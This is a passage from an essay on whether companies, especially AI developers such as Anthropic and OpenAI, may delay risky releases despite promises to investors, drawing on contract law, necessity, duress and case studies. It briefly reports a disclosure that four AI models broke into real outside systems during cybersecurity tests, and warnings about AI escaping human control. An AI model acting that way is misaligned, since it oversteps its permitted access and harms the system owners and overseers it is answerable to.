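Owens doubts that it is wrong to accept a promise, even when the person accepting it can foresee trouble. If a friend in Australia insists on being best man, despite the cost and his commitments at home, the groom may accept and leave him to work out how to get there. Likewise, an investor who suspects that a schedule is tight can leave the company to work out how to meet it safely. This doesn't settle how much investors can claim when they foresaw the danger itself.

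Promises that are wicked in themselves are hard to identify. Owens points out that someone who recruits a bank robber would usually be delighted if the money were free for the taking. He wants the money and does not care about the robbery. By that standard, a contract to dump toxic waste in a river is not wicked either, because the customer only wants cheap disposal. For companies, a more useful test is whether a term would still apply once everyone knew of the danger. The term "release by December" leaves this open, but "release by December whatever the safety tests show" would clearly still apply. An investor who insists on the second wording is asking for the wrongful act itself.

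If a contract does not say whether the company may delay a release for safety, delaying may not breach it. Riedener and Schwind quote W. D. Ross's remark that people leave most of the conditions on their promises unstated, because conversation would otherwise be very tedious. A promised release date may carry an unstated condition that the product will be reasonably safe. Such a condition is more plausible for a chief executive's remark at a meeting than for a contract that lists six permitted reasons for delay and leaves out safety.

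Some companies have also promised the public not to release unsafe products. Thomas Hobbes thought that an earlier promise cancels any later one that conflicts with it, so a safety pledge would cancel a release date the company agreed to afterwards. Owens shows that the order of the promises cannot determine which one to keep. Someone who promises to have lunch with one friend and then promises to help another move house may have to miss the lunch if the move cannot go ahead without him. A company therefore should not ignore its safety pledge just because it promised investors a date first.

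### How courts treat tainted contracts

American courts generally refuse to enforce illegal promises, though Guerra-Pujol (2016), in *Immoral Promises*, notes many exceptions. The general test is in section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. A term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Public policy here means the public interests that legislation and earlier judgments protect.

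In favor of enforcement, courts weigh the parties' justified expectations, what they would forfeit if enforcement were denied, and any special public interest in enforcing the term. Against it, they weigh the strength of the policy, whether refusing enforcement would further it, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how closely that misconduct was connected to the term. The case for enforcing an ordinary release date would be fairly strong, because investors paid in good faith and the date itself requires no misconduct. The case would be much weaker for a clause that required release regardless of safety test results.

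The UK Supreme Court also weighed several factors in *Patel v Mirza* (2016). Patel had paid Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information, which would have been a crime. The information never came, and Mirza did not place the bets but kept the money. The majority considered the purpose of the law that was broken, any other relevant public policies, and whether denying the claim would be a proportionate response to the illegality. Under the ruling, Patel got back what he had paid, but not the profit he had hoped to make. A court could similarly make a company return investors' money without holding it to a dangerous promise.

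If an early release is dangerous but legal, a court may find that the release date doesn't violate public policy and enforce the contract. Enforcement need not endanger the public, because courts usually order a company that breaks a contract to pay damages, not to perform it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Lon Fuller and William Perdue argued in the 1930s that such damages are best understood as compensation for what people lose by relying on a promise. Measured that way, investors would recover what their money could have earned elsewhere, which may be far less than $4 billion.

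## Obligations taken on when the danger was foreseeable

In the release example, the managers learn of the danger only after they have promised a release date. But many real companies already know about a danger when they take investors' money, and some of their investors know too. It seems unfair for those investors to demand their full return once the danger appears.

A foreseeable danger could affect an investor's claim in three ways. It could cancel the obligation, so that she has no complaint if the company delays the release. It could weaken the obligation, so that safety overrides it more easily. Or it could replace the duty to release early with a duty to compensate her. The effect depends largely on what the company told her before she invested.

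### What two AI companies told their investors

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was unusually blunt with investors. When it announced a new for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) said that all investors signed agreements putting its charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It also said it would merge with a like-minded organization to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors then got nothing. Its website later advised investors that they could lose everything and should think of their investment as a donation, according to heise online's *Investments are donations*. The company's operating agreement, quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain, gave its mission precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit".

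Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 had 93 pages of risk factors, against 38 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic linked its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" to AI that people misuse or turn into a weapon, or that operates with a high degree of autonomy. It added that AI's growing role in its own research could push progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and investors bought them (Anthropic, 2026).

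OpenAI told investors which side it would take if its mission and their returns conflicted, whereas Anthropic's risk factors mainly described how investors might lose money. An investor can accept that a disaster might wipe out her shares without agreeing that the company should give up profits to prevent one. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus gave buyers some notice that the company might do so, since it sets out the directors' duty to balance competing interests, but it did not indicate how much buyers might have to give up.

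### When a warning cancels the obligation

Owens's holiday example helps show the effect of a clear warning. The traveller's promise to her friend requires her to ignore a more attractive invitation, but not her own health. If she is hurt just before leaving and the injury alone justifies staying at home, the promise no longer binds her and she does not wrong her friend.

A company can settle in advance which reasons it may consider. OpenAI's early investors agreed that the charter would come first, so they had no claim to a profitable release that the charter ruled out. OpenAI had never promised them such a release, so there was no promise to cancel.

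An exception for safety doesn't excuse every delay, though. In another version of Owens's case, the injury is too slight to justify staying at home, and the traveller wrongs her friend by cancelling because of the better invitation. A company would similarly wrong its investors if it blamed a delay on a minor safety worry when the real reason was that its managers wanted to work on something else.

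A company can also give this kind of notice only as long as it can raise money on those terms. In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit business, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. A lender, unlike a donor, expects repayment. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all of the company's owners have held the same traditional stock since October 2025. The public had no vote on the change, although the attorneys general of California and Delaware discussed it with OpenAI for nearly a year.

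### Whether a warning reduces the obligation's weight

Suppose a share is worth $100 if a product comes out on time and $80 if the company delays it. Buyers who know that there is a 1 in 4 chance of delay should pay about $95. If the company then delays the product, a buyer who wants it to treat her loss as though nobody had warned her is asking to keep the lower price and also have the protection she gave up to get it. Lawyers call the underlying principle assumption of risk, which means that someone who knowingly and freely accepts a risk cannot complain if the harm occurs.

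Discounting warned investors' losses could change the decision in the release example, where waiting costs investors about 3.1 times as much as the expected lives saved are worth at the regulators' figure. If the company counts those losses at half their value, the ratio falls to 1.6. A board with a disproportion factor of 2 would then have to wait, although it could release if it counted the losses in full. Under Hand's formula, which has no such factor, the board would have to wait only if it counted each dollar lost at less than about 32 cents.

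A warning is a reason for investors to bear the loss themselves, but discounting the loss because of it is hard to justify. Hand's formula measures the size of a loss, and $4 billion would have bought the same things whether or not its owners foresaw the delay.

With a disproportion factor of 4, the board could justify releasing only by counting its broken promise to investors as another $1.2 billion on top of their loss. If the company told investors in advance that it would delay for safety, it breaks no promise by waiting, so the board can't add the $1.2 billion and has to wait.

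Companies could abuse even this limited discount by warning investors about everything. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its shares for individual investors. Reading at 250 words a minute, such an investor would need more than four and a half hours to finish the filing's 69,800 words on risk. Even a long warning may not be frank. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and that it mentions existential risk only briefly. Companies also have a reason to be vague. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors that people who sue it might cite its public statements about AI's dangers. A warning should therefore weaken an investor's claim only if it is specific enough for her to understand what the company might give up, and why.

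Some investors never see a warning because someone else invests for them. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office oversees the city's pension investments, urged Anthropic to pause its share sale until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. A fund manager may know about such concerns while the teachers and nurses whose money is invested do not. If the manager takes a reckless risk with those savings, their complaint is against the manager.

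Accepting a risk also binds only the person who accepts it. A spectator who sits beside an ice rink accepts the chance that a puck will hit her, but she cannot accept that risk for a pedestrian outside. Similarly, Anthropic's stockholders can agree to risk their own savings but cannot accept a risk to humanity on other people's behalf.

### The deceived investor's claim

Suppose the company knows about the 1 in 4 chance of delay and hides it. A deceived investor pays $100 for a share that she would have valued at $95 had she known. Her case differs from that of an investor who pays $100 when neither she nor the company could have known of the danger.

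| Investor | Price paid | Loss if the company delays | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | $95 | $15 | An explanation |
| Could not have known | $100 | $20 | An explanation, and damages if a contract guaranteed the date |
| Deceived | $100 | $20 | An apology and compensation of $5 to $20 |

The deceived investor should get at least $5, because the lie added that much to the price. If she would not have bought the share had she known the truth, $20 is fairer, because it puts her back where she started. The investor who could not have known has lost just as much, but nobody misled her, and ordinary stockholders accept that a business may suffer bad luck.

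A deceived investor has a claim against the people who deceived her, but the deception does not give the company a stronger reason to deliver the early release it promised. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith deserves her money back from the thief, but the bicycle still belongs to its owner. Similarly, the people whom an early release would endanger had no part in deceiving the investor and owe her nothing. If deceiving investors strengthened the case for an early release, a company could improve its moral position towards the public by lying to its investors.

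A board weighing costs can also make the mistake of counting compensation as an additional loss. Suppose the company deceived all the investors who would lose the $4 billion, and other owners have to compensate them in full. The total loss is still $4 billion, because the payment only moves it from one group to another. A board that counted both the loss and the payment would put the cost at $8 billion, or 6.3 times the benefit of waiting. With a disproportion factor of 4, it would then release a product it should hold back.

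The managers who lied should pay first, starting with any bonuses they earned from the sale. If the company pays, the cost falls on all its owners, including some who did nothing wrong and perhaps the deceived investors.

### What a company may promise when it is unsure

Honest companies have to make promises before they know how safety tests will turn out. Alida Liberman's *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* (2019) sets four conditions for making a promise: its aim must be morally permissible, it must not deceive, and the person must make it in good faith and with a realistic view of herself. Liberman thinks a promise can meet these conditions even if the person is unsure she can keep it, provided her uncertainty comes from outside circumstances. But if she doubts her own resolve, the promise is in bad faith or unrealistic. Liberman's main example is campaign promises, which she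 thinks politicians often should not make for this reason.

On this account, a company may promise investors that it will release a product in December if the product passes its safety tests. Nobody knows what the results will be, but that uncertainty lies outside the company, and investors can see it in the wording of the promise. A promise to release the product in December regardless of the results fails the first condition if it commits the company to endangering people without justification.

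A company's pledge to put safety first is less reliable than it looks, because keeping it depends largely on how managers behave when safety becomes expensive, and they may privately doubt that they would keep it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell raised this worry with Ortutay, asking whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their guardrails as competition grew, including from Chinese models that answer more freely. Managers who expect to break the pledge should not make it, because investors and the public will both rely on it. They could make the pledge more realistic by giving the decision to someone with less to gain, as OpenAI did in 2019 by letting only directors without a financial stake vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

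### Conflicts of a company's own making

Perhaps a company that had always acted rightly would never have to choose between its investors and the public. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held that people are forced to choose between two wrongs only because they have already done something wrong. Alan Donagan defended a similar view in the 1970s and 1980s. Someone who knowingly makes two incompatible promises will have to break one, but this shows no flaw in morality, because she should not have made both.

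Owens thinks people can face conflicting obligations through no fault of their own, and that many such conflicts are ordinary. A parent may have to choose between keeping a promise to have lunch with a friend and picking up a child who needs a lift home from school. In the release example, the managers seem equally blameless if they could not have known of the danger when they promised the release date. A defender of Donagan could reply that the promise carried an unstated condition about safety, so there is no real conflict, but not every contract leaves room for such a condition.

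The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus also thought that blameless people could face real dilemmas. She argued in 1980 that this does not make their moral rules inconsistent, because rules are consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible situation. She concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that, as far as possible, they can meet all their obligations.

A company that follows Marcus's advice has to consider slowing down before it signs contracts that make that expensive. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and Mills reports that some of these agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand. Failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion he says Anthropic has in hand. By taking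 on these commitments, Anthropic has given itself a strong financial reason not to slow down, even though it has warned investors that its models may advance faster than its safety measures.

Anthropic has a serious reason for making these commitments. Ortutay reports that the company told investors it might be unable to train competitive models without enough computing power, and a company that has fallen behind may have less influence over how its rivals behave. This is a reason to buy computing power, but it does not show that every contract had to be so rigid. Anthropic could have tried to pay more for the right to cancel, or kept a reserve large enough to cover the minimum payments during a pause. If suppliers refused such terms, or they would have cost too much, the company is less to blame for the conflict.

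Terrance McConnell distinguishes dilemmas that people impose on themselves from those that the world imposes on them. Companies often face a mixture of the two. In the mission version of the release example, the company did not create the disease, but its managers chose the release date. They may also have put off safety work they could have done a year earlier. If so, the 2,000 patients who die during a delay die partly because the managers put off that work.

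### Why fault does not settle what to do next

Someone who is to blame for a conflict still has to decide what to do about it. The philosopher Thomas Hill argued that morality must guide people in their current situation, even if they got there by acting badly. A theory that covered only how they should have acted earlier would not help the many people who have already acted badly.

Owens gives an example in which someone can make the right choice and still be at fault. She has knowingly borrowed more than she can repay. It may be clear that she should now repay one lender and not the other, perhaps because the first needs the money more. She should still feel guilty towards the lender she does not repay, and having too little money for both is no excuse.

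The same holds for a company that recklessly promised an early release. Its recklessness is no reason to release a dangerous product or to withhold a treatment whose benefits justify the risk. In the mission version, making the company wait as a punishment would mostly harm its patients. Outsiders do have more reason to check the company's facts, because managers who were careless about their promises may also have been careless about their risk estimates.

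Fault matters in deciding who should bear the cost. If the company could avoid endangering the public by cancelling its managers' bonuses and selling a profitable division, it should do so before asking outsiders to accept any risk, because its managers and owners, unlike the outsiders, helped create the problem. Investors who knew about the danger and pressed for an early date have little ground to object. Whether a company can plead necessity in an emergency it created is partly a legal question, and courts often reject that defence.

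### Who owes what afterwards

Whatever the company chooses, it may still owe something, called a moral remainder, to the people who lose out. If it waits, it should promptly tell investors what it has found and how long the delay will last, even if it warned them at the start, so that they can decide whether to sell or plan for a smaller return. Investors whose contracts set a date have a claim to whatever damages those contracts provide.

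In the mission version, the company also owes the patients an honest explanation, and it should use the year of delay to do the safety work that justified waiting. If the delay was unavoidable, it may owe them nothing more. If its managers skipped that work earlier to save money, the company owes the families an apology and probably compensation, even though waiting is now the right decision.

If the company releases the product, it should tell the people at risk what the danger is and watch for early signs of an accident. It should also keep enough money or insurance to compensate victims, as far as that is possible. Managers who acted in good faith may not need to pay victims personally, but those who concealed the danger have a much stronger duty to do so.

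Investors may also owe something to the people their company harms. The law normally limits a stockholder's loss to what she paid for her shares, so victims can go uncompensated even if stockholders have already made large profits. Stockholders can also sell before anything goes wrong. At Anthropic's share sale, existing stockholders sold about 23.6 million shares, worth almost $2 billion at the offer price, and they will lose nothing on those shares if the company later causes a disaster. A seller who knew of a danger to the public and profited from it would have no good moral reason to keep all of the profit while the victims went uncompensated, even if no court could make her give it up.

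## Financial pressure, competition and necessity as excuses

Companies that have endangered people often say they had no choice, because money was running out or a competitor was about to take the market. Such a reply can be a justification or an excuse, a distinction the philosopher J. L. Austin drew in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was wrong. A driver who runs a red light to get a dying passenger to hospital has a justification. Someone who offers an excuse admits the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it. A driver forced at gunpoint to run over a pedestrian has, at best, an excuse.

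The difference between a justification and an excuse affects what everyone else should do. If the company in the release example is justified in releasing its product now, other companies in its position may do the same, and nobody should stop them. If it only has an excuse, regulators should stop the next such release, even if they treat the managers responsible for this one leniently.

### Necessity and duress

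Criminal lawyers have worked out conditions for the defences of necessity and duress. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, treats necessity as a justification (section 3.02) and duress as an excuse (section 2.09).

| Condition | Necessity | Duress |
|---|---|---|
| Grave threat | Any harm or evil, to the person who acts or to someone else | Unlawful force against a person, used or threatened |
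| No reasonable alternative | The person must believe that the act is necessary to avoid the harm | A person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted |
| Proportion | The harm avoided must be greater than the harm the law aims to prevent | No separate test |
| No fault in getting there | A reckless or negligent person loses the defence to crimes of recklessness or negligence | A person who recklessly got into the situation loses the defence |

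The Code's drafters gave the example of someone who floods a farm by breaking a dike, the only way to save a town, knowing that people on the farm will die. The mission version of the release example resembles this case, since 2,000 patients would die during a delay and an early release adds 90 expected deaths. But the Code withdraws the defence if the legislature has plainly settled the matter, so a company could not use it to get around a law against selling unapproved medicines.

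The ordinary version of the necessity defence does little to excuse the company, because the managers would have to show that a $4 billion loss is a greater evil than 90 expected deaths. A priority rule is supposed to settle that question, so calling the release "necessary" adds nothing to the argument.

Duress fits even less well, because English courts require a threat of death or serious injury. An investor who threatens to sell her shares and a competitor who threatens to launch first are both acting within their rights, and neither is threatening violence. In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a cocaine smuggler said he had been deep in debt and that criminals had threatened to kill him and to reveal his homosexuality. The Court of Appeal held that only the threat to his life or safety could support the defence, although that threat did not have to be his only reason for acting.

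### Why losing money rarely qualifies

In *State v. Moe* (1933), the Supreme Court of Washington upheld the convictions of unemployed people who had taken groceries from a shop during the Depression, and said that economic necessity had never been a defence to a criminal charge. A fall in the share price is a less sympathetic excuse than hunger, and can hardly justify endangering the public.

A company might answer that it faces ruin, not just a bad year, but bankruptcy is much less serious for a company than death is for a person. Stockholders lose only what they invested, creditors divide what is left, and a buyer may keep the useful parts of the business running. Workers can suffer badly, and so can pensioners whose savings were all in the company. Their losses matter, but other people can usually compensate them without endangering anyone. The exception is a company whose collapse would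 itself cost lives, such as the only maker of a vital drug. Even then, the justification would be the patients' lives rather than the company's survival, and the company would have to show that nobody else could take over its factory.

When HSE, the British safety regulator, considers the cost of a precaution, it ignores whether the company can afford it and whether the project is viable. It says it must offer companies a level playing field and so cannot consider their size or financial position. Suppose two identical chemical plants each need a $10 million valve, and one owner is rich and the other nearly broke. If the poorer owner could skip the valve, people living near that plant would have less protection for reasons that have nothing to do with them. The poorer owner could also undercut the richer one, who would then have a reason to claim that it couldn't afford the valve either.

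A company that cannot pay for a required precaution has to close. This is severe, but a company that can stay in business only by endangering its neighbours is shifting part of its costs onto them. If a government wants to save the jobs, it can pay for the precaution.

### Pressure that a company brought on itself

The fourth condition, that the person was not at fault for the situation, is the hardest for companies to meet. In *R v Hasan* (2005), a man convicted of aggravated burglary said he acted because a violent drug dealer had threatened him and his family. He had come to know the dealer while working as a driver for a woman who ran a prostitution business. The House of Lords restored his conviction. Lord Bingham held that people lose the defence of duress if they voluntarily associated with criminals and foresaw, or should have foreseen, the risk of being compelled by threats of violence.

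A company that takes investors' money can foresee pressure at least as clearly as Hasan could. But Lord Bingham wanted to discourage people from joining criminals, whereas society wants companies to raise money. If foreseeing pressure were enough to rule it out as an excuse, no company with investors could ever use it. A fairer test would be whether the company could have prepared for the pressure at a reasonable cost, for example by keeping a cash reserve or by promising "December if the tests are clear" instead of "December".

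The Model Penal Code has a useful compromise for people who plead necessity after carelessly causing the emergency themselves. Suppose a camper carelessly starts a forest fire and then has to burn down a farmer's barn to stop the fire from reaching a village. He has a defence to a charge of deliberately burning the barn, but not to a charge that requires only negligence. He can therefore act to save the village and still be held responsible for his carelessness. Managers who put off safety work until they faced a dilemma of their own making are in much the same position.

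Someone who acts rightly from necessity may still have to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm began. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves damaged the dock by throwing the ship against it. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that leaving would have been imprudent, but it upheld an award of $500 because the shipowner had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Two judges dissented, arguing that the crew had not been careless and that anyone who rents out a dock accepts the risk of storms.

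On the majority's principle, a company that rightly releases a product early should compensate the people it injures, because it chose to protect its own interests by risking their safety. Compensation would not replace a priority rule, though, because the company in the release example could pay the regulators' figure for each death and still expect to profit from an early release. Money also cannot repair a person the way the court could assume it would repair the dock.

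### What financial pressure does to safety

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel tested whether pressure from investors leads to injuries. Stock analysts forecast each company's profits, and share prices often fall when a company misses the forecast. Caskey and Ozel matched American companies' results with these forecasts and with injury records that workplaces had sent to the federal safety agency. Injury and illness rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher when companies met or barely beat the forecast than when they missed it or beat it comfortably.

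General bad management doesn't easily explain this pattern. Badly run companies should miss their forecasts more often, but the companies that missed had fewer injuries than those that barely met them. Caskey and Ozel also found that companies that barely met their forecasts had increased employees' workloads and cut discretionary spending, which can include maintenance and training. The study is observational, and it covers injuries to workers, not to the public.

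Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compares accident rates at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because a crash can itself hurt an airline's profits. A margin five percentage points higher went with about 5% fewer accidents the following year, and the link was clearest among the smaller airlines. A poorly run small airline might be both unprofitable and unsafe, so the figures do not prove that lack of money caused the accidents.

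Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The final report of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020) listed production pressure among the main causes of the disaster. Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. At a meeting in 2013, employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

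The committee also found that, in a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did safety work on the regulator's behalf, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure. In 2018, a senior manager at the 737 factory urged his superior to halt production, saying that the military had stopped operations over smaller safety concerns. His superior replied that the military did not have to make a profit. Boeing earned more than $10 billion that year, so it was far from insolvency. An inquiry into a disaster can show how pressure affected particular decisions, but not how often companies under similar pressure build safe aircraft.

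### Whether predictable pressure excuses less

Caskey and Ozel found that the link between narrowly met forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were stronger and where insurance premiums rose more sharply after injuries. Companies under the same kind of pressure therefore behaved differently when unions or insurers gave them a reason to, which suggests that the pressure was resistible. This weakens the argument that if most managers cut corners under pressure, a reasonably firm manager might not have been able to resist it.

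The evidence also makes it harder for a company to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. Airline executives in 1960 might not have known that low profit margins were associated with accidents, but a board today can consult the research and protect its safety staff before a bad financial year. For example, it can give an engineer with no bonus at stake the power to stop a launch.

How much pressure excuses someone also depends on their position in the company. An inspector who signs a form because she would otherwise lose her job and her children's health insurance has a partial excuse, though not a justification. Her directors can hardly rely on the same pressure, because they applied it to her by setting the schedule.

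### The argument from less careful rivals

A company may also argue that holding back would put the public in more danger, because a less careful rival would take the lead.

Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

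Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that was not strong evidence of high risk, and longer studies took so long that newer models had overtaken the ones under study.
- Governments had moved slowly on safety and now put economic growth and competitiveness first.
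- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had called its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that what matters to the public is the total risk from all developers. By this reasoning, if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

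Bernard Williams gave a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with small children, can have a job developing chemical weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do it more enthusiastically. Judged by results, George should accept. Williams thought this left out each person's special responsibility for what he himself does. George's case also differs from an AI company's because he could do good by working slowly, whereas the company keeps its lead only by working fast, which may make its rivals hurry.

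As an invented example, suppose a disaster has a 12% chance of happening if a rival leads and an 8% chance if a careful company does. If the careful company enters the race, it has an even chance of leading, so the overall risk falls from 12% to 10%. But if its entry also makes everyone skip tests, and this adds more than two percentage points to the risk, the public would be safer if it had stayed out. Nobody can measure that effect well, and the company has a strong motive to believe it is small.

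Even if the effect were zero, the priority rules would give different answers. By racing, the company removes six percentage points of risk that its rivals would have caused and creates four of its own, so it prevents 1.5 expected deaths for each one it causes. That ratio is below a threshold of 2 and far below one of 10. An ex ante contractualist would reply that the same people are in danger either way and that racing improves each person's prospects. The argument from rivals is therefore much stronger for those who look at each person's total risk than for those who think causing a death is much worse than failing to prevent one.

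### Whether Anthropic's case meets the conditions

The argument is awkward as a plea of necessity. Anthropic gave up its commitment because it expected an emergency, but it states in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

Its defenders reasonably answer that managers who doubt they would keep a promise should withdraw it openly and early, before anyone relies on it in a crisis. Anthropic also kept some conditional commitments for models that could fully automate the work of its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that competitors have contained the risk, it will match them or delay until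 it can. Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

These commitments are weak because Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold, and may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. If that is right, Anthropic's decision helped create the circumstances it cited as its reason.

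In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and R. Jay Wallace. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the center also cited the dropped pause commitments and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company wants "a race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and show that careful development can succeed commercially.

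Anthropic can point to some results. Within months of its first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese state control, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). But these examples also count against the claim that restraint by one company achieves nothing. Rivals copied the policy when it still included the promise to pause, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026. Anthropic might well lose its lead if it paused for several years, but it evidently didn't lose it by holding Mythos back for four months.

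Anthropic also cannot easily use a lack of money as an excuse. Mowshowitz describes it as profitable, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is unsure whether it is acceptable for people to build a technology that threatens everyone if they can do it more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. Under the condition about alternatives, a company that says it is trapped in a race likewise has to show that it has tried to end the race.

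### Whether the law blocks a joint slowdown

The companies could instead slow down together. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers and that building it too fast was reckless, and he called on the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that within a week subscribers had sued all four companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid AI services.

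AI companies that formally agreed to pause development would run a real legal risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. A formal agreement to pause looks like one of these, and the compliance checks and penalties for defectors that would make it work would also help prove that it existed. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves on the ground that low prices would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it had caused.

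Others think the companies exaggerate the obstacle antitrust law poses. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said there was no need to wait for one. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

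Antitrust law forbids agreements between companies, so it does not excuse a company's own decision to keep racing. Felstead notes that a company may lawfully pause alone, although he agrees with Anthropic that this would achieve little. He also describes a scheme in which each company signs a separate contract with an independent auditor that can trigger a pause. This arrangement would be easier to defend than a direct agreement, though it could still be challenged. The cleanest solution would be a statute requiring every developer to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies would then be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

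Congress has not passed such a statute, but a company can still publish the conditions under which it would stop, support bills that would bind both it and its rivals, and pay for ways to check compliance. Amodei says that Anthropic has long advocated well-considered regulation, while the Center for AI Safety accuses the company of weakening the bills that came up. If the center is right, Anthropic helped create the situation it complains of, and its plea that it had no alternative fails for the same reason as Hasan's plea of duress. If Amodei is right, the plea is much stronger, but it excuses only moving fast enough to stay close to rivals, not trying to pull further ahead.

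## How company law and AI company charters rank the duties

Company law and a company's own charter limit which priority rule its directors can choose. OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations, so their directors are subject to the same state law. But the two companies have added very different arrangements of their own.

### Legality before profit

Delaware law puts obeying the law ahead of profit without exception. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), stockholders of a coal company sued its directors after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. They argued that the directors had let the company flout mine safety rules to produce more coal. The Delaware Court of Chancery denied the stockholders' request to block a merger, but it took their claim against the directors seriously. "Delaware law does not charter law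 breakers," it wrote. Directors who knowingly seek profit through illegal acts are disloyal to the company, even if those acts make it money.

This is a form of lexical priority. A board may not treat fines as a cost of production and weigh them against the value of the coal. Because the rule covers only *knowing* violations, it avoids the paralysis that a ban on all risk would cause. A company with thousands of employees will almost certainly break some regulation every year, but its directors are not disloyal just because they keep it running.

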